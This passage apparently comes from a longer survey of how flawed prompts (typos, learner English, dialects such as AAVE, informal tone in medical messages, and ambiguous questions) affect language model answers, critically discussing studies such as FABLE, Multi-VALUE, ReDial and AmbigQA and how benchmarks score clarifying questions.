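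A wrong conversion is most serious when the resulting request still makes sense. *Kikai gakushuu* can mean "machine learning" or, with one different character, "learning opportunities". If a user asks for a good introduction to *kikai gakushuu* and the software picks the wrong version, the model may give a sensible answer to a question the user didn't mean to ask. Unless something else in the prompt reveals the error, this is a content flaw, like the autocorrected "can't" in the train example.

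### What typo tests hold fixed

Except in open-ended writing, these tests all keep the reference answer, so a model can only do well by answering. They also often leave no room for any other response, such as asking "Did you mean *machine learning*?" Zhao and colleagues allowed five tokens per answer on XNLI and on their exam questions, and Mibayashi and Ohshima told the models to output only A, B, C or D.

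The tests also aim to keep all the information in the prompt. Typos make "York" harder to read, but a model that can read through them can still identify where the journey starts. Adding more typos can't reproduce a prompt that never mentions York, because the model then has to detect that the starting point is missing. Typo scores don't measure that ability directly, and experiments are needed to show whether they predict it.

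Finally, each typo test has only one turn, so it doesn't include follow-up messages like those Claude.ai users sent to repair misunderstandings. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a mistake that a user would correct in seconds from one that nobody would notice.

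## Non-standard grammar, dialect and informal style

A prompt without spelling mistakes can still differ from the edited English of a benchmark. A *learner error* breaks a rule of the grammar the writer was trying to follow, as in the second-language version of the train question ("which train I must take for arrive Leeds"). A *dialect* is a variety of a language with its own regular rules. *Informal style* covers choices a fluent writer makes, such as fragments, slang, lower case or a dramatic tone. Dictated prompts are loose in the same way, but speech recognition also adds errors.

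A tester can't always tell from a sentence alone whether it contains a mistake or follows the grammar of a dialect. "He speak English" is a mistake if a learner is aiming for standard English, but it is regular grammar in dialects where the verb keeps the same form for every subject. A grammar checker built for standard English would flag it either way, so an automatic count of grammar errors in a chat log can include dialect speakers' ordinary sentences.

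### The objection to calling dialect a flaw

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for testing software on English dialects, defines a dialect as linguists do, as a set of features that a group of speakers shares, whatever the group's social status. By this definition, standard American English is one dialect among many. If a model can answer a question asked in standard English but fails when the same question is asked in Indian English, the likely cause is its training data, since developers' content filters can exclude text in other dialects. Calling the Indian English prompt imperfect blames the speaker for a gap in the model's training.

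The definition of a prompt flaw as something that makes a request harder to recover is open to this objection, because it doesn't specify who is trying to recover the request. A prompt in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is clear to people who speak AAVE, but *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that many English speakers have trouble understanding the dialect. A panel of ordinary readers is therefore not a neutral standard either, because a panel with no AAVE speakers might reject prompts that are clear to AAVE speakers.

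The objection is a reason to test dialect, but a low score should then be read as a flaw in the model rather than in the speaker's English. Ziems and colleagues want software to be "dialect invariant", meaning that it performs equally well when the dialect changes. Each dialect needs its own score, because an average over dialects, typos and random capitals would hide worse performance for one group of users. Speakers of the dialect need to write or check the prompts. A model also shouldn't earn credit for correcting the user's English before it answers.

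Lin and colleagues do not accept switching to standard English as a solution, because it makes users give up the style they prefer to get the full benefit of a product. Much the same applies to learner errors. The writer might agree that the sentence is wrong, but if its meaning can be recovered, a worse answer is still the model's failure.

### FABLE and the parts of fluency

The most detailed evidence on learner English comes from FABLE, a dataset that Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) built in *Lost in Translation* to find out which parts of fluency matter. They used a 1981 rubric for grading learners' essays on five dimensions, each with four levels, and wrote an instruction for each level.

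| Dimension | What it covers | What the lowest level calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Relevance and development of ideas | Vague, off-topic or insufficient ideas |
| Organization | Order, coherence, paragraphs | Ideas that are hard to follow |
| Vocabulary | Range and choice of words | Few words, often the wrong ones |
| Language Use | Grammar and sentence construction | Errors that often stop the reader understanding |
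| Mechanics | Spelling, punctuation, capitals | Errors everywhere, so the text is hard to read |

The experiment then worked as follows:

1. **Collect real requests.** The researchers took the first message from writing-related conversations in the public logs WildChat and ShareLM. They kept about 174,000, of which 61,871 were in Chinese.
2. **Translate them at different levels.** A language model, Qwen3-32B, translated Chinese requests into English that matched a given profile, such as good grammar with poor spelling. Each request had ten random profiles and four in which all five dimensions were at the same level.
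3. **Filter the translations.** Automatic checks removed faulty output, which left 190,911 English variants.
4. **Collect responses.** The researchers drew a random sample of 5,000 variants and gave the same sample to 34 open models.
5. **Grade the responses.** An LLM judge scored each response from 1 to 5. It saw a clean translation of the request, not the flawed version that the model had answered.

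In one example, the lowest-level variant begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". Despite its non-standard grammar, it keeps all the user's requirements, including the requested length of about 120 words.

The researchers used a regression to estimate how response quality changed with each dimension, controlling for the other dimensions, model size and family, and prompt and response length. Each additional point of fluency on the four-point scale was associated with an increase in quality of 0.04 to 0.14 points on the five-point scale. By comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with an increase of 0.21 points.

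Each dimension has a small effect. The main regression covers four dimensions, because the researchers dropped Organization. If the four effects are additive, a prompt at the lowest level on all four dimensions would score roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points below one at the highest level on all four.

Zhou and colleagues also examined the language of the responses. Models rarely copied spelling or grammar errors from the prompt, but prompts with weaker content, organization or vocabulary got responses that were weaker in the same ways. This could put learners at a disadvantage if they use a chatbot to make up for limited English. It could also help some of them, since a learner may want an email in words they understand.

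### Weak places in the FABLE result

The Content dimension, which had one of the larger effects on quality, is the most serious problem for anyone interested in wording. A translator who follows the lowest-level instruction has to make the ideas vague. In the train question, this could turn "by 9 a.m. this Friday" into "in the morning sometime". That is a content flaw, and a model couldn't recover the missing time however well it understood broken English. The judge would still mark the response against the clean request.

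To check for this, Zhou and colleagues had people rate how well 100 translations kept the original meaning. The average rating was 4.13 out of 5, and the ratings had almost no correlation with the assigned levels (−0.11 for Content). So the translations mostly kept their meaning, but a sample of 100 can't rule out a modest loss at the lowest levels, which matters because the effect to be explained is also modest.

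The researchers dropped Organization from the regression because the other variables predicted more than 80% of its variation. Levels assigned mostly at random shouldn't be that predictable from one another, so the regression probably used an LLM judge's scores for the finished prompts rather than the assigned levels. If so, a prompt could get a low Content score because the user's request contained little detail, and part of the "fluency" effect would come from what people asked for.

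To reduce that risk, the researchers also compared pairs of real requests with similar meanings. Content, Vocabulary and Mechanics still had positive effects, but Organization had almost none and Language Use had a negative one, so prompts with better grammar got slightly worse responses. This comparison used only three models, none of which were among the 34. The finding that responses mirror the prompt's higher-level qualities comes from the same three models, although the abstract reports it for 34.

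The conclusion that surface mistakes matter less than higher-level qualities also needs qualification. Mechanics, which includes spelling, had one of the larger effects on response quality, ahead of Vocabulary and Language Use. The study shows that models don't reproduce surface errors, but those errors can still make their answers less useful.

The judges agree only moderately with people. On 100 responses, the quality judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the average of two human graders. The fluency judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the known proficiency levels of 656 learner texts. Random mistakes by a judge would tend to hide small effects, but a consistent bias could create them, and even a small bias could produce an effect of 0.04 points.

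One such bias might come from requests to edit or critique a text. The translation step rewrites the whole message, so a low profile adds mistakes to the pasted text as well as the request. A model that points out the spelling mistakes in the pasted text would be answering well, but the judge sees the text without them.

### Errors in translation instructions

In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring result about learners' phrasing. They added seven types of error to four instructions from a translation competition, leaving the passages and the names of the two languages intact. They ran these prompts on six models, with 500 passages for each of three language pairs.

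To compare different errors, they measured how similar each damaged instruction was to the original, then calculated the correlation between similarity and translation quality. A correlation near 1 means that quality fell steadily as the instruction became less similar to the original, while one near 0 means there was no consistent trend.

| Error type | Example or method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
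| Uniform | Random typing errors, up to the point of nonsense | 0.77 |
| Phonetic | "Translejt de following lajn" (a Polish speaker's spelling) | 0.75 |
| "Lazy user" | Spelling errors with informal wording | 0.65 |
| Orthographic | "Tranzlate dhiss" | 0.49 |
| Second-language writer | Spelling errors with learner phrasing | 0.44 |
| Register | "change lang English -> German" | 0.44 |
| Phrasal | "Make this text in German from English" | 0.18 |

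Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that models are sensitive to spelling errors but not to learners' phrasing. The correlations support this less strongly than they seem to. A correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how much quality is lost, so correlations of 0.49 for spelling errors and 0.18 for phrasal errors don't mean that spelling errors do nearly three times the damage. The phrasal errors also had only two levels, because there are few ways to reword a short instruction, and this narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely.

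Each overall figure is also an average over just four instructions. For phrasal errors, the four values are 0.51, 0.59, 0.30 and −0.67. The negative value comes from the plainest instruction ("Translate the following text from..."), which often worked better after rewording. Without that instruction, phrasal errors average 0.47 and orthographic errors 0.43, so the difference disappears. Phonetic spelling remains well above both, at 0.81.

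The choice of starting instruction mattered more than most of the errors. A good instruction with a few mistakes could outperform a poor one in flawless English, and the best instruction for one model could be the worst for another. For example, the GPT model did well with an instruction divided by "###" headings, while other models tended to copy parts of it into their output. Researchers who build a test on a single clean prompt could therefore mistake a quirk of that prompt for the effect of an error.

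The researchers read samples of the output and found that the translations themselves changed little. Scores often fell because the model added text, such as "here is your translation", a copy of the source sentence or an explanation of its word choices. The automatic metrics compare the whole output with a reference translation, so these additions lower the score. A human reader could ignore them, but a program designed to receive only a translation could not. The GPT model's lower scores, however, more often reflected worse translations.

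Some models often produced a valid translation even when the instruction was unreadable, with errors in at least 70% of its characters, though one treated the instruction as a cipher and tried to decode it. The models could apparently infer the task from the language names and the passage. This result is specific to tasks that a model can guess from the material. Given only the word "Leeds" and a timetable, a model could not tell whether the user wants the fastest train, the cheapest or the last one before 9.

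### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' findings on spelling are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In FABLE, Mechanics had a larger effect than Vocabulary or Language Use, and in the translation study, phonetic misspellings had a more consistent effect than awkward phrasing. Neither study gives much evidence that bad grammar does more harm than bad spelling when the meaning is clear.

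The main disagreement is about features above the sentence level, and the choice of task could explain it. In translation, the source passage almost entirely determines the right output. In a request for a story or an email, the prompt has to supply the facts, purpose and audience, so a poorly developed prompt gives the model less to use. Schmidtová and colleagues included nothing comparable to the Content dimension.

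Where the errors occur matters for the same reason. Errors in an instruction such as "Translate this" leave the passage to be translated intact, while FABLE's profiles affect the entire message. PromptRobust and MulTypo differ in the same way.

The quality measures also detect different failures. An automatic translation metric penalises a friendly introduction that a chatbot user might not mind. FABLE's judge rates helpfulness, relevance and detail, so it should penalise an introduction less but will give a lower score to a response that misses the point. If the two teams had swapped metrics, they might have reported different effects from the same responses.

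### What happens when learners write the prompts

Both studies generated their errors, whereas *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) had people write the prompts. The study collected 12,519 contributions from 124 native and non-native speakers of English for ten datasets, and tested five models. Each writer saw a task and its intended answer, then wrote the missing part of the prompt. For instance, a writer might write a product review to match a given rating, and the model then had to work out the rating from the review.

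On tasks with an objectively correct answer, accuracy was at most about one percentage point higher for native speakers' prompts than for non-native speakers' (94% against 93% for GPT-4o). On the food-review task, however, GPT-4o identified the intended rating in 84% of non-native speakers' reviews and only 77% of native speakers'. When it misjudged a native speaker's review, it usually took the review to be more positive than the writer meant. Native speakers may have expressed criticism less directly, which would have made their meaning harder to recover despite their fluent English.

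The one-point gap probably understates the problem for learners in general, because most of the writers rated their English at C1 or C2, the two highest levels on the European scale. The researchers also removed contributions from people who misunderstood the task, which is sensible for a test of models but may have excluded some of the weakest writing.

On writing tasks, all five models scored higher overall with non-native speakers' prompts, though this varied by dataset. This may be partly because the metric compared each response with the same model's response to the original prompt. When paraphrasing, non-native speakers often kept the original sentence and swapped in synonyms, while native speakers rewrote it more freely. Staying close to the original could therefore raise the score without improving the response.

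Telling the model about the writer had a much larger effect. Claude Sonnet's accuracy on non-native speakers' prompts was 63% when it was told to respond as if to a non-native speaker, and 87% when it was falsely told that the writers were native speakers. The prompts were the same, so the 24-point difference came from the label. Sonnet had answered some of the English prompts in Spanish, French or Indonesian.

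This matters for products that store information about their users. A model may handle learner English well but respond badly to a profile that mentions the user's first language, and a test that only changes the wording of the prompt would miss this problem.

### Rule-based tests of dialect

Multi-VALUE tests how language models handle dialect by using rules to rewrite standard American English. Ziems and colleagues used a linguists' database of grammatical features from English varieties around the world, and turned 189 of its 235 features into rules covering 50 dialects. One rule turns "There's some food in the fridge" into "It's some food in the fridge". The program always applies features that are obligatory in the chosen dialect, and applies rare ones 30% of the time and those in between 60% of the time.

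Like a typo generator, the approach can convert an existing test while keeping its answers, but its changes follow the grammar of a real dialect. Speakers of ten dialects checked the output, and each of the 92 rules with enough examples was right at least 81% of the time. But errors accumulate when many rules apply at once. Only 66.1% of the changed questions in Indian English were entirely right, compared with 82.7% in Chicano English, where the program makes fewer changes.

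The researchers then tested RoBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era, on questions about a passage. They changed the questions but left the passage in standard English, as happens when a dialect speaker asks about an ordinary document.

| Dialect of the questions | Trained on standard English | Relative drop | Trained on the same dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 81.8 | | 81.8 |
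| Chicano | 81.5 | 0.4% | 81.5 |
| Appalachian | 79.1 | 3.3% | 81.8 |
| Urban African American | 76.6 | 6.4% | 81.1 |
| Indian | 76.1 | 7.0% | 80.3 |
| Colloquial Singapore | 68.8 | 15.9% | 80.2 |

The relative drops here use the formula given earlier. Ziems and colleagues report larger drops for this test, such as 18.9% for Singapore English, because they divide the loss by the lower score.

The last column supports the argument that the fault lies with the model rather than the questions. After training on rule-generated Singapore English, the same kind of model lost less than two points on questions where it had previously lost 13, so the questions were answerable. Part of this gain could come from learning the program's rules, but there was also a smaller gain on Indian English questions that speakers had corrected (from 77.7 to 80.5).

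A single figure for "dialect" would hide most of the variation in the table. Chicano English had almost no effect on this test, partly because the rules changed only about a fifth of the questions. The effect also depends on the task. In English-to-German translation, Singapore English reduced one model's score from 39.6 to 22.3, a relative drop of 44%.

### Dialect written by its speakers

Rules can't capture everything in a dialect. Multi-VALUE, for example, leaves out vocabulary because few systematic rules describe it. Lin and colleagues therefore hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems from seven existing tests of coding, maths, logic and planning. Other AAVE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAVE checked that they kept the essential information. The resulting test, ReDial, contains the original and rewritten versions of each problem.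 The scores below are the proportion of problems solved.

| Model | Standard English | AAVE | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 0.892 | 0.866 | 2.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.865 | 0.810 | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.832 | 0.716 | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 0.826 | 0.784 | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.663 | 0.599 | 9.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.489 | 0.480 | 1.8% |
| Average of all 13 models | 0.597 | 0.529 | 11.4% |

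The drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B. Planning problems make up a fifth of the test but account for about 80% of the correct answers GPT-4o lost. Its score on them fell from 0.783 to 0.312, but only from 0.762 to 0.662 when it was prompted to reason step by step. The dialect may have affected whether GPT-4o worked through a problem before answering, as well as how well it understood the question.

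ReDial also directly compares AAVE with typos. Lin and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 9.4 on the standard prompts and 17.5 on the AAVE ones. They then changed characters and whole words in the standard prompts until the perplexity was as high as for AAVE. The two larger models in this comparison still did worse on the AAVE prompts than on the altered standard ones.

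This is some of the best evidence that a typo test can miss a wording problem. The damaged prompts were even at a disadvantage, since deleting words can remove information, whereas the AAVE writers were told to keep it. But the comparison covers only three models, and the result didn't hold for the smallest.

Rule-generated AAVE also did less harm than the versions written by AAVE speakers, even with the rules at their most extreme. By contrast, the rules used by Ziems and colleagues slightly overestimated the loss on Indian English. The difference is probably due to how each team made its human-written set. Speakers of Indian English corrected sentences that the program had already changed, so their versions couldn't move far from its rules. The AAVE speakers rewrote the problems freely and used phrases that no rule would have produced, such as "wrap it up" where the original had "encode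 the answer".

That freedom can make prompts less specific. "Wrap it up" may be natural AAVE, but it loses detail if nothing else in the prompt specifies how to encode the answer. Lin and colleagues list unclear references to quantities among the causes of errors in maths. They also describe a case in which GPT-4o mistook the required function name for part of a general statement. A program with the wrong function name fails automatic testing even if its logic is right. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from lost details or strict grading.

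Memorization may also explain part of the gap. The original problems are public, so models may have seen them during training. A misspelled problem still nearly matches the memorized text, but a rewritten one does not, whatever its dialect. Testing a second set of rewrites in standard English would show how much of the gap is due to the dialect.

The researchers also tried telling the models to put each prompt into standard English before answering. This usually raised scores for both AAVE and standard prompts, but AAVE prompts with the extra step still scored below standard prompts without it. The responses also tended to be longer, so AAVE speakers would pay more to use this step.

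All these models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-o1, the only one trained to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drop of the GPT models, so the gap may have narrowed in newer systems. Checking this would require a new test, because average scores on standard English don't measure the gap.

### Tone in messages to a medical chatbot

Informal style is hardest to treat as mere wording when the tone carries information. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied how non-clinical features of a text affect models' clinical decisions. They altered patients' messages in nine ways, including adding dramatic language ("colourful"), hesitant language ("uncertain") and typos. They recorded, in percentage points, how recommendations from GPT-4, two Llama models and a medical model shifted.

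| Change to the message | Managing the problem at home | Visiting a clinician | Using further medical resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

Colourful language shifted all three kinds of advice more than typos did. It also made models more likely to reduce the care they recommended, by 6.5 points for advice on managing the problem at home, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.0 for typos. Uncertain language had a larger effect than typos on two kinds of advice but a smaller effect on advice about visits. Testing only for typos would therefore have missed much of the instability.

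Not every shift is clearly a mistake. Gourabathina and colleagues designed the changes to preserve the clinical facts, but a small language model wrote the colourful and uncertain versions, and the colourful ones were about 10 to 15% longer than the originals. If it turned "more fatigued than usual" into "utterly exhausted", a doctor might reasonably respond differently. The shift towards *less* care is more worrying, because a more dramatic account of the same symptoms hardly justifies recommending less care.

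*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) tests both models and clinicians on medical cases with changes to gender, style and format. If clinicians also change their advice in response to tone, an invariance test holds the model to a standard that clinicians themselves don't meet. That standard may still be right, but the tester has to justify it.

### Dictated and mixed-language prompts

None of these studies tests dictated prompts, and typos are a poor substitute for speech-recognition errors. Typos mostly produce strings that aren't words, while speech recognition usually produces real words, sometimes the wrong ones. In "Which train should I take to reach leads by 9", it is easy to see that "leads" should be "Leeds". But if someone asks aloud "Is the 8:14 direct?" and the software writes "8:40", the prompt is still a sensible question, about another train in the timetable. That mistake is as hard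 to detect as the wrong Japanese conversions described earlier.

FABLE also lacks prompts that mix languages, because Zhou and colleagues kept only messages in which every sentence was in the same language. Mixing languages doesn't necessarily remove information, though. A reader who knows English and Spanish can fully understand "Which train from York should I take para llegar a Leeds antes de las 9 this Friday?"

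The correct train is still the same, but the answer could reasonably be in English, Spanish or a mixture of the two. A tester has to decide before scoring which of these to accept, or the test may count a correct answer in Spanish as a failure to understand the question.

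## Ambiguous requests

An ambiguous request has a different right answer for each reading, whereas dialect and learner grammar don't change the right answer. For example, "Which train from York should I take to reach Leeds by 9 on Friday?" could mean 9 a.m. or 9 p.m. The right answer is the 8:14 for a traveller with a morning meeting and an evening train for one going to a late dinner.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing detail

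People often call a request ambiguous when it is vague or underspecified instead. "Which train gets me to Leeds early on Friday?" is *vague*. "Early" has one meaning here but no sharp boundary: 7:00 is early, noon isn't, and 9:30 is borderline. "Which train should I take to reach Leeds by 9 a.m. this Friday?" is *underspecified*. It has one reading, but the starting point is missing.

Linguists have a test for telling ambiguity from generality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) illustrates with two sentences. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true if the speaker means a riverbank, so "bank" is ambiguous. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction, so "aunt" is general. It has only one meaning, which doesn't specify which side of the family she is on.

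The train question roughly passes this test. The train arrives at 9:04 a.m., so "The 8:40 gets in by 9, but it doesn't get in by 9" is true if the first 9 means 9 p.m. and the second means 9 a.m. A strict linguist might object that "9" has a single meaning, a position on the clock, and that the writer left out "a.m." or "p.m." This objection matters less to a tester, who needs to know whether the question has a short list of readings with different answers.

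Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, define a question as ambiguous if some of its valid answers can't all be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be the capital of the same Georgia. "Where is the Colosseum?" isn't ambiguous, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct under the same reading. Many automatic detectors sample several answers from a model and treat variety as a sign of ambiguity, so they would flag both questions.

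### Where the readings come from

| Source | Prompt | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Word sense | How do I get rid of a mole? | The animal under the lawn, or the mark on the skin |
| Grammar | List hotels near stations with parking. | The hotels have parking, or the stations do |
| Scope | All of these recipes aren't vegetarian. What can I cook for a vegetarian? | None of the recipes is vegetarian, or only some are |
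| Reference | Write to Anna's mother and say she has won the prize. | Anna won, or her mother did |

*Scope* is the part of a sentence that a word such as "not" or "every" applies to. In the recipe prompt, "not" can apply to each recipe, in which case the model should suggest something new, or to the claim about all of them, in which case it should pick from the list.

"By 9 on Friday" is closest to the last row, because the reader has to work out which 9 the writer means. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) classifies a similar case this way, "next December" written in March, which could mean this year's December or next year's.

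People also leave things open in ways that these textbook types don't cover. In a sample of 100 questions from AmbigQA, a benchmark built from Google searches, the most common problem was that a question could refer to more than one event (39%). For example, one person asked which season of *Grey's Anatomy* two characters get married in, but they marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. Only 23% of the questions were unclear about which person or thing they referred to, such as a question about the American footballer Clay Matthews that could mean the father or the son.

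### Collecting every reading with its answer

In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) wanted models to find all the answers to a question instead of one. They took 14,042 questions from an existing test that assumed each question had a single answer. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer, then rewrote the question for each one, changing as little as possible.

One of the questions is "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The annotators found two answers:

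- It came out at the Odeon Leicester Square, where it had its premiere, on 4 November 2001.
- It came out in cinemas on 16 November 2001.

The model has to produce the same list. Its score is an F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answers that it gave). A model that gives only 16 November has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. On the original test, the same response would have received full marks or nothing, depending on which date was in the answer key.

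A stricter score also measures whether the model can explain the difference between the readings. It compares the words the model added or removed when rewriting the question with those the annotators added or removed. If the annotators changed "made" to "wrote" and the model added "in 2012", the model gets zero, even if the two questions are otherwise identical.

More than half of the development and test questions had several answers. That rate is high, but the questions came from search queries, and many of the ambiguities only became apparent after someone had read the relevant Wikipedia pages. Annotators also found it hard to list every answer. When two of them worked on the same question, the F1 between their lists averaged only 60.8 out of 100.

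Min and colleagues describe the answers to each question as equally plausible. This is doubtful for the Harry Potter question, since most people who ask when a film came out probably mean in cinemas. The data doesn't show how many people would intend each reading.

Some of the questions may not be ambiguous. Lee and colleagues relabelled part of the data for their own benchmark, QuireQA, and found 206 questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous but whose answers were compatible. One asks where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and its supposedly different answers are a mountain peak, a state and a country. Only 414 of the 1,679 AmbigQA questions in QuireQA (25%) count as ambiguous under its stricter definition. The definition doesn't explain the whole difference, since QuireQA also leaves out questions whose answers change over time.

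### Recognising readings

Liu and colleagues built AmbiEnt, a benchmark that tests whether a model can recognize that a sentence has several meanings. It contains 1,645 pairs of English sentences, about 35% of them ambiguous. For each pair, the task is to decide whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. AmbiEnt allows more than one label per pair, unlike most tests of this kind.

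In one pair, the first sentence is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and the second is "The cat was not hit by a car". If "I'm afraid" means "I'm worried that", the cat may be fine, so the second sentence could be true or false. If it means "I'm sorry to tell you that", the second sentence is false. The correct answer therefore includes both labels, each with a rewrite of the first sentence.

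Liu and colleagues also gave this pair to nine crowdworkers who could choose only one label. Seven chose "open" and two chose "false". When the workers saw the rewritten versions, all nine agreed on the label for each. They had disagreed about what the sentence meant, and a test with one label per pair would have marked some of them wrong for a reasonable reading.

The models faced three tests:

1. **Write out the readings.** Human judges accepted GPT-4's readings for 32% of a sample of 50 items. They accepted the dataset's own readings about 90% of the time.
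2. **Judge statements about the readings.** The model had to say whether a sentence "may mean" or "can only mean" a given reading. GPT-4 was right 63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it agreed that the sentence may mean either one, but also that it can *only* mean the first and can *only* mean the second.
3. **Predict what comes next.** A model that has both meanings in view should find text that follows from either one more likely than text that follows from a slightly different sentence. FLAN-T5, an older open model, did this for 81% of items. GPT-4 couldn't take this test because its interface didn't reveal the necessary probabilities.

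FLAN-T5 had the best score on the third test but got nothing right on the first, so a model's score on one test of ambiguity is a poor predictor of its score on another. The items are also harder than ordinary sentences, because most came from a process that searched for sentence patterns on which people had disagreed, then kept the items for which a classifier's predictions were uncertain.

Whether a model recognizes ambiguity can also depend on how the tester words the instruction. In *Trick or Neat* (2025), the small open model Mistral-v0.3 scored from 18% to 82% on one set of ambiguous items, depending on that wording.

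More recent results suggest that mid-sized open models are still weak at recognizing ambiguity. On QuireQA's factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B identified ambiguous questions with an F1 of 3.7 when given a plain question-answering prompt, and 45.3 when its instructions mentioned ambiguity. Labelling every question ambiguous would score 49.7. Lee and colleagues' own detector, which looks for contradictions among candidate answers, scored 61.3.

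The detector's overall score of 89.1 is less impressive than it seems, because 1,512 of the 2,249 ambiguous queries in QuireQA are visibly defective, such as "what is the", and a simple classifier can recognise these without any subject knowledge. The other 737 look like complete questions, and on those the detector's F1 was about 66, even though it was given a relevant passage for some of them.

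### Asking or silently choosing

A model that can spot ambiguity may still not mention it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models the same 1,000 AmbigQA questions twice, once to answer and once to judge as ambiguous or not. Most models correctly labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when judging them, but almost always gave a direct answer when asked to answer. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in only about 5% of responses to ambiguous questions.

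Su and Cardie found a real gap between how models label ambiguous questions and how they answer them, but their conclusion that models know more about ambiguity than they show may be too strong. Most of the models were noticeably worse at recognising unambiguous questions than ambiguous ones, so part of their success came from a tendency to call questions ambiguous. If a model applies that label to 70% of the ambiguous questions and 60% of the clear ones, it can barely tell them apart. The answering task also asked for a direct answer, which may have discouraged clarifying questions, and the newest model tested was GPT-4.1.

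Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested two more recent models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in conversation. Both companies have since released newer ones. For each question, the researchers created one simulated user per reading, with a short list of what that user wants. Suppose the user in the train example wants to arrive by 9 p.m.:

- If the model names the 8:14, the user corrects it, and the test records a wrong assumption.
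- If the model asks "Morning or evening?", the user replies "Evening", with no penalty.
- If the model asks about something not on the list, such as first or standard class, the user tells it to use its best judgment, and the test records an irrelevant question.

The conversation ends when the model gives the answer the user wants, or after ten turns. It is *clean* if the model makes no wrong assumptions and asks no repeated or irrelevant questions. The models were not told that the questions were ambiguous.

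| Test | Questions | Readings | Clean, GPT-5.4 | Clean, Claude Opus 4.6 | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (facts) | 1,142 | 3,649 | 31.8% | 30.5% | 31.3% |
| Ambrosia (database queries) | 1,141 | 2,689 | 36.0% | 37.6% | 42.4% |
| nvBench 2.0 (charts) | 747 | 2,251 | 19.9% | 19.2% | 33.2% |

The last column is the number of questions divided by the number of readings. A model that picks one valid reading of each question without asking for clarification would get this score, because it would satisfy exactly one of that question's simulated users. On AmbigQA, both models scored about the same as this. On the other two tests they scored lower, probably because their first answers sometimes matched none of the listed readings. A model that always asked the right clarifying question could score 100%.

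Telling GPT-5.4 to ask a question whenever it detected ambiguity reduced its wrong assumptions on AmbigQA from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But the model also asked an average of 1.83 repeated questions per conversation, and the share of clean conversations fell to 24.6%. A prompt that the researchers refined using sample conversations from the same three tests did better, with 39.5% clean conversations. Whether an extra question is worth the user's time depends on how serious a wrong guess would be.

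The test doesn't allow for one sensible response, answering both readings. "The 8:14 for 9 a.m., or the 20:14 for 9 p.m." would suit either traveller. AmbigQA would give this response full marks, but Dutta and colleagues exclude such responses from their evaluation and suggest treating each answer as a separate assumption.

### Why an invariance test can't score an ambiguous prompt

Suppose a tester runs an invariance test that shortens "by 9 a.m. this Friday" to "by 9 on Friday". The new prompt has two correct answers, the 8:14 and an evening train, say the 20:14, but the answer key contains only the 8:14. The tester could try to fix this by changing the key. The table shows what four responses would score under each version of the key, with 1 as full marks. In the last column, a morning traveller and an evening traveller each send the prompt, and the score is the share of them who get the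 right train without correcting the model.

| Response | Only the 8:14 counts | Either train counts | Both trains required | Two travellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the 8:14." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Take the 20:14." | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gives both trains, with the time each is for | Depends on the grader | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Do you mean morning or evening?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the original answer key, a lucky guess scores higher than a clarifying question, as in the earlier example without "from York". Accepting either train makes this worse, because a model that guesses without asking is always marked correct. Requiring both trains rewards a model for noticing the two readings, but a clarifying question still scores zero.

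The method in the last column solves the problem by reversing the invariance test, keeping the prompt the same and changing the reference answer. A single guess made without asking can't be right for both travellers, so lucky guesses average out. Dutta and colleagues do essentially this, and it requires a simulated user who can reply.

The first column also doesn't show whether a model that names the 8:14 stated its assumption. One model may write "Assuming you mean 9 a.m., take the 8:14", while another may miss the evening reading and name only the train. An evening traveller would spot the mistake immediately in the first response, but might not in the second. To reward the first model, the grader has to read the whole response and not just look for the train.

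In Su and Cardie's tests, models without any supporting passages answered an average of 54% of the unambiguous questions correctly and 46% of the ambiguous ones. The models almost never asked which reading the user meant, but a conventional accuracy score does not measure this.

### How often a guess is good enough

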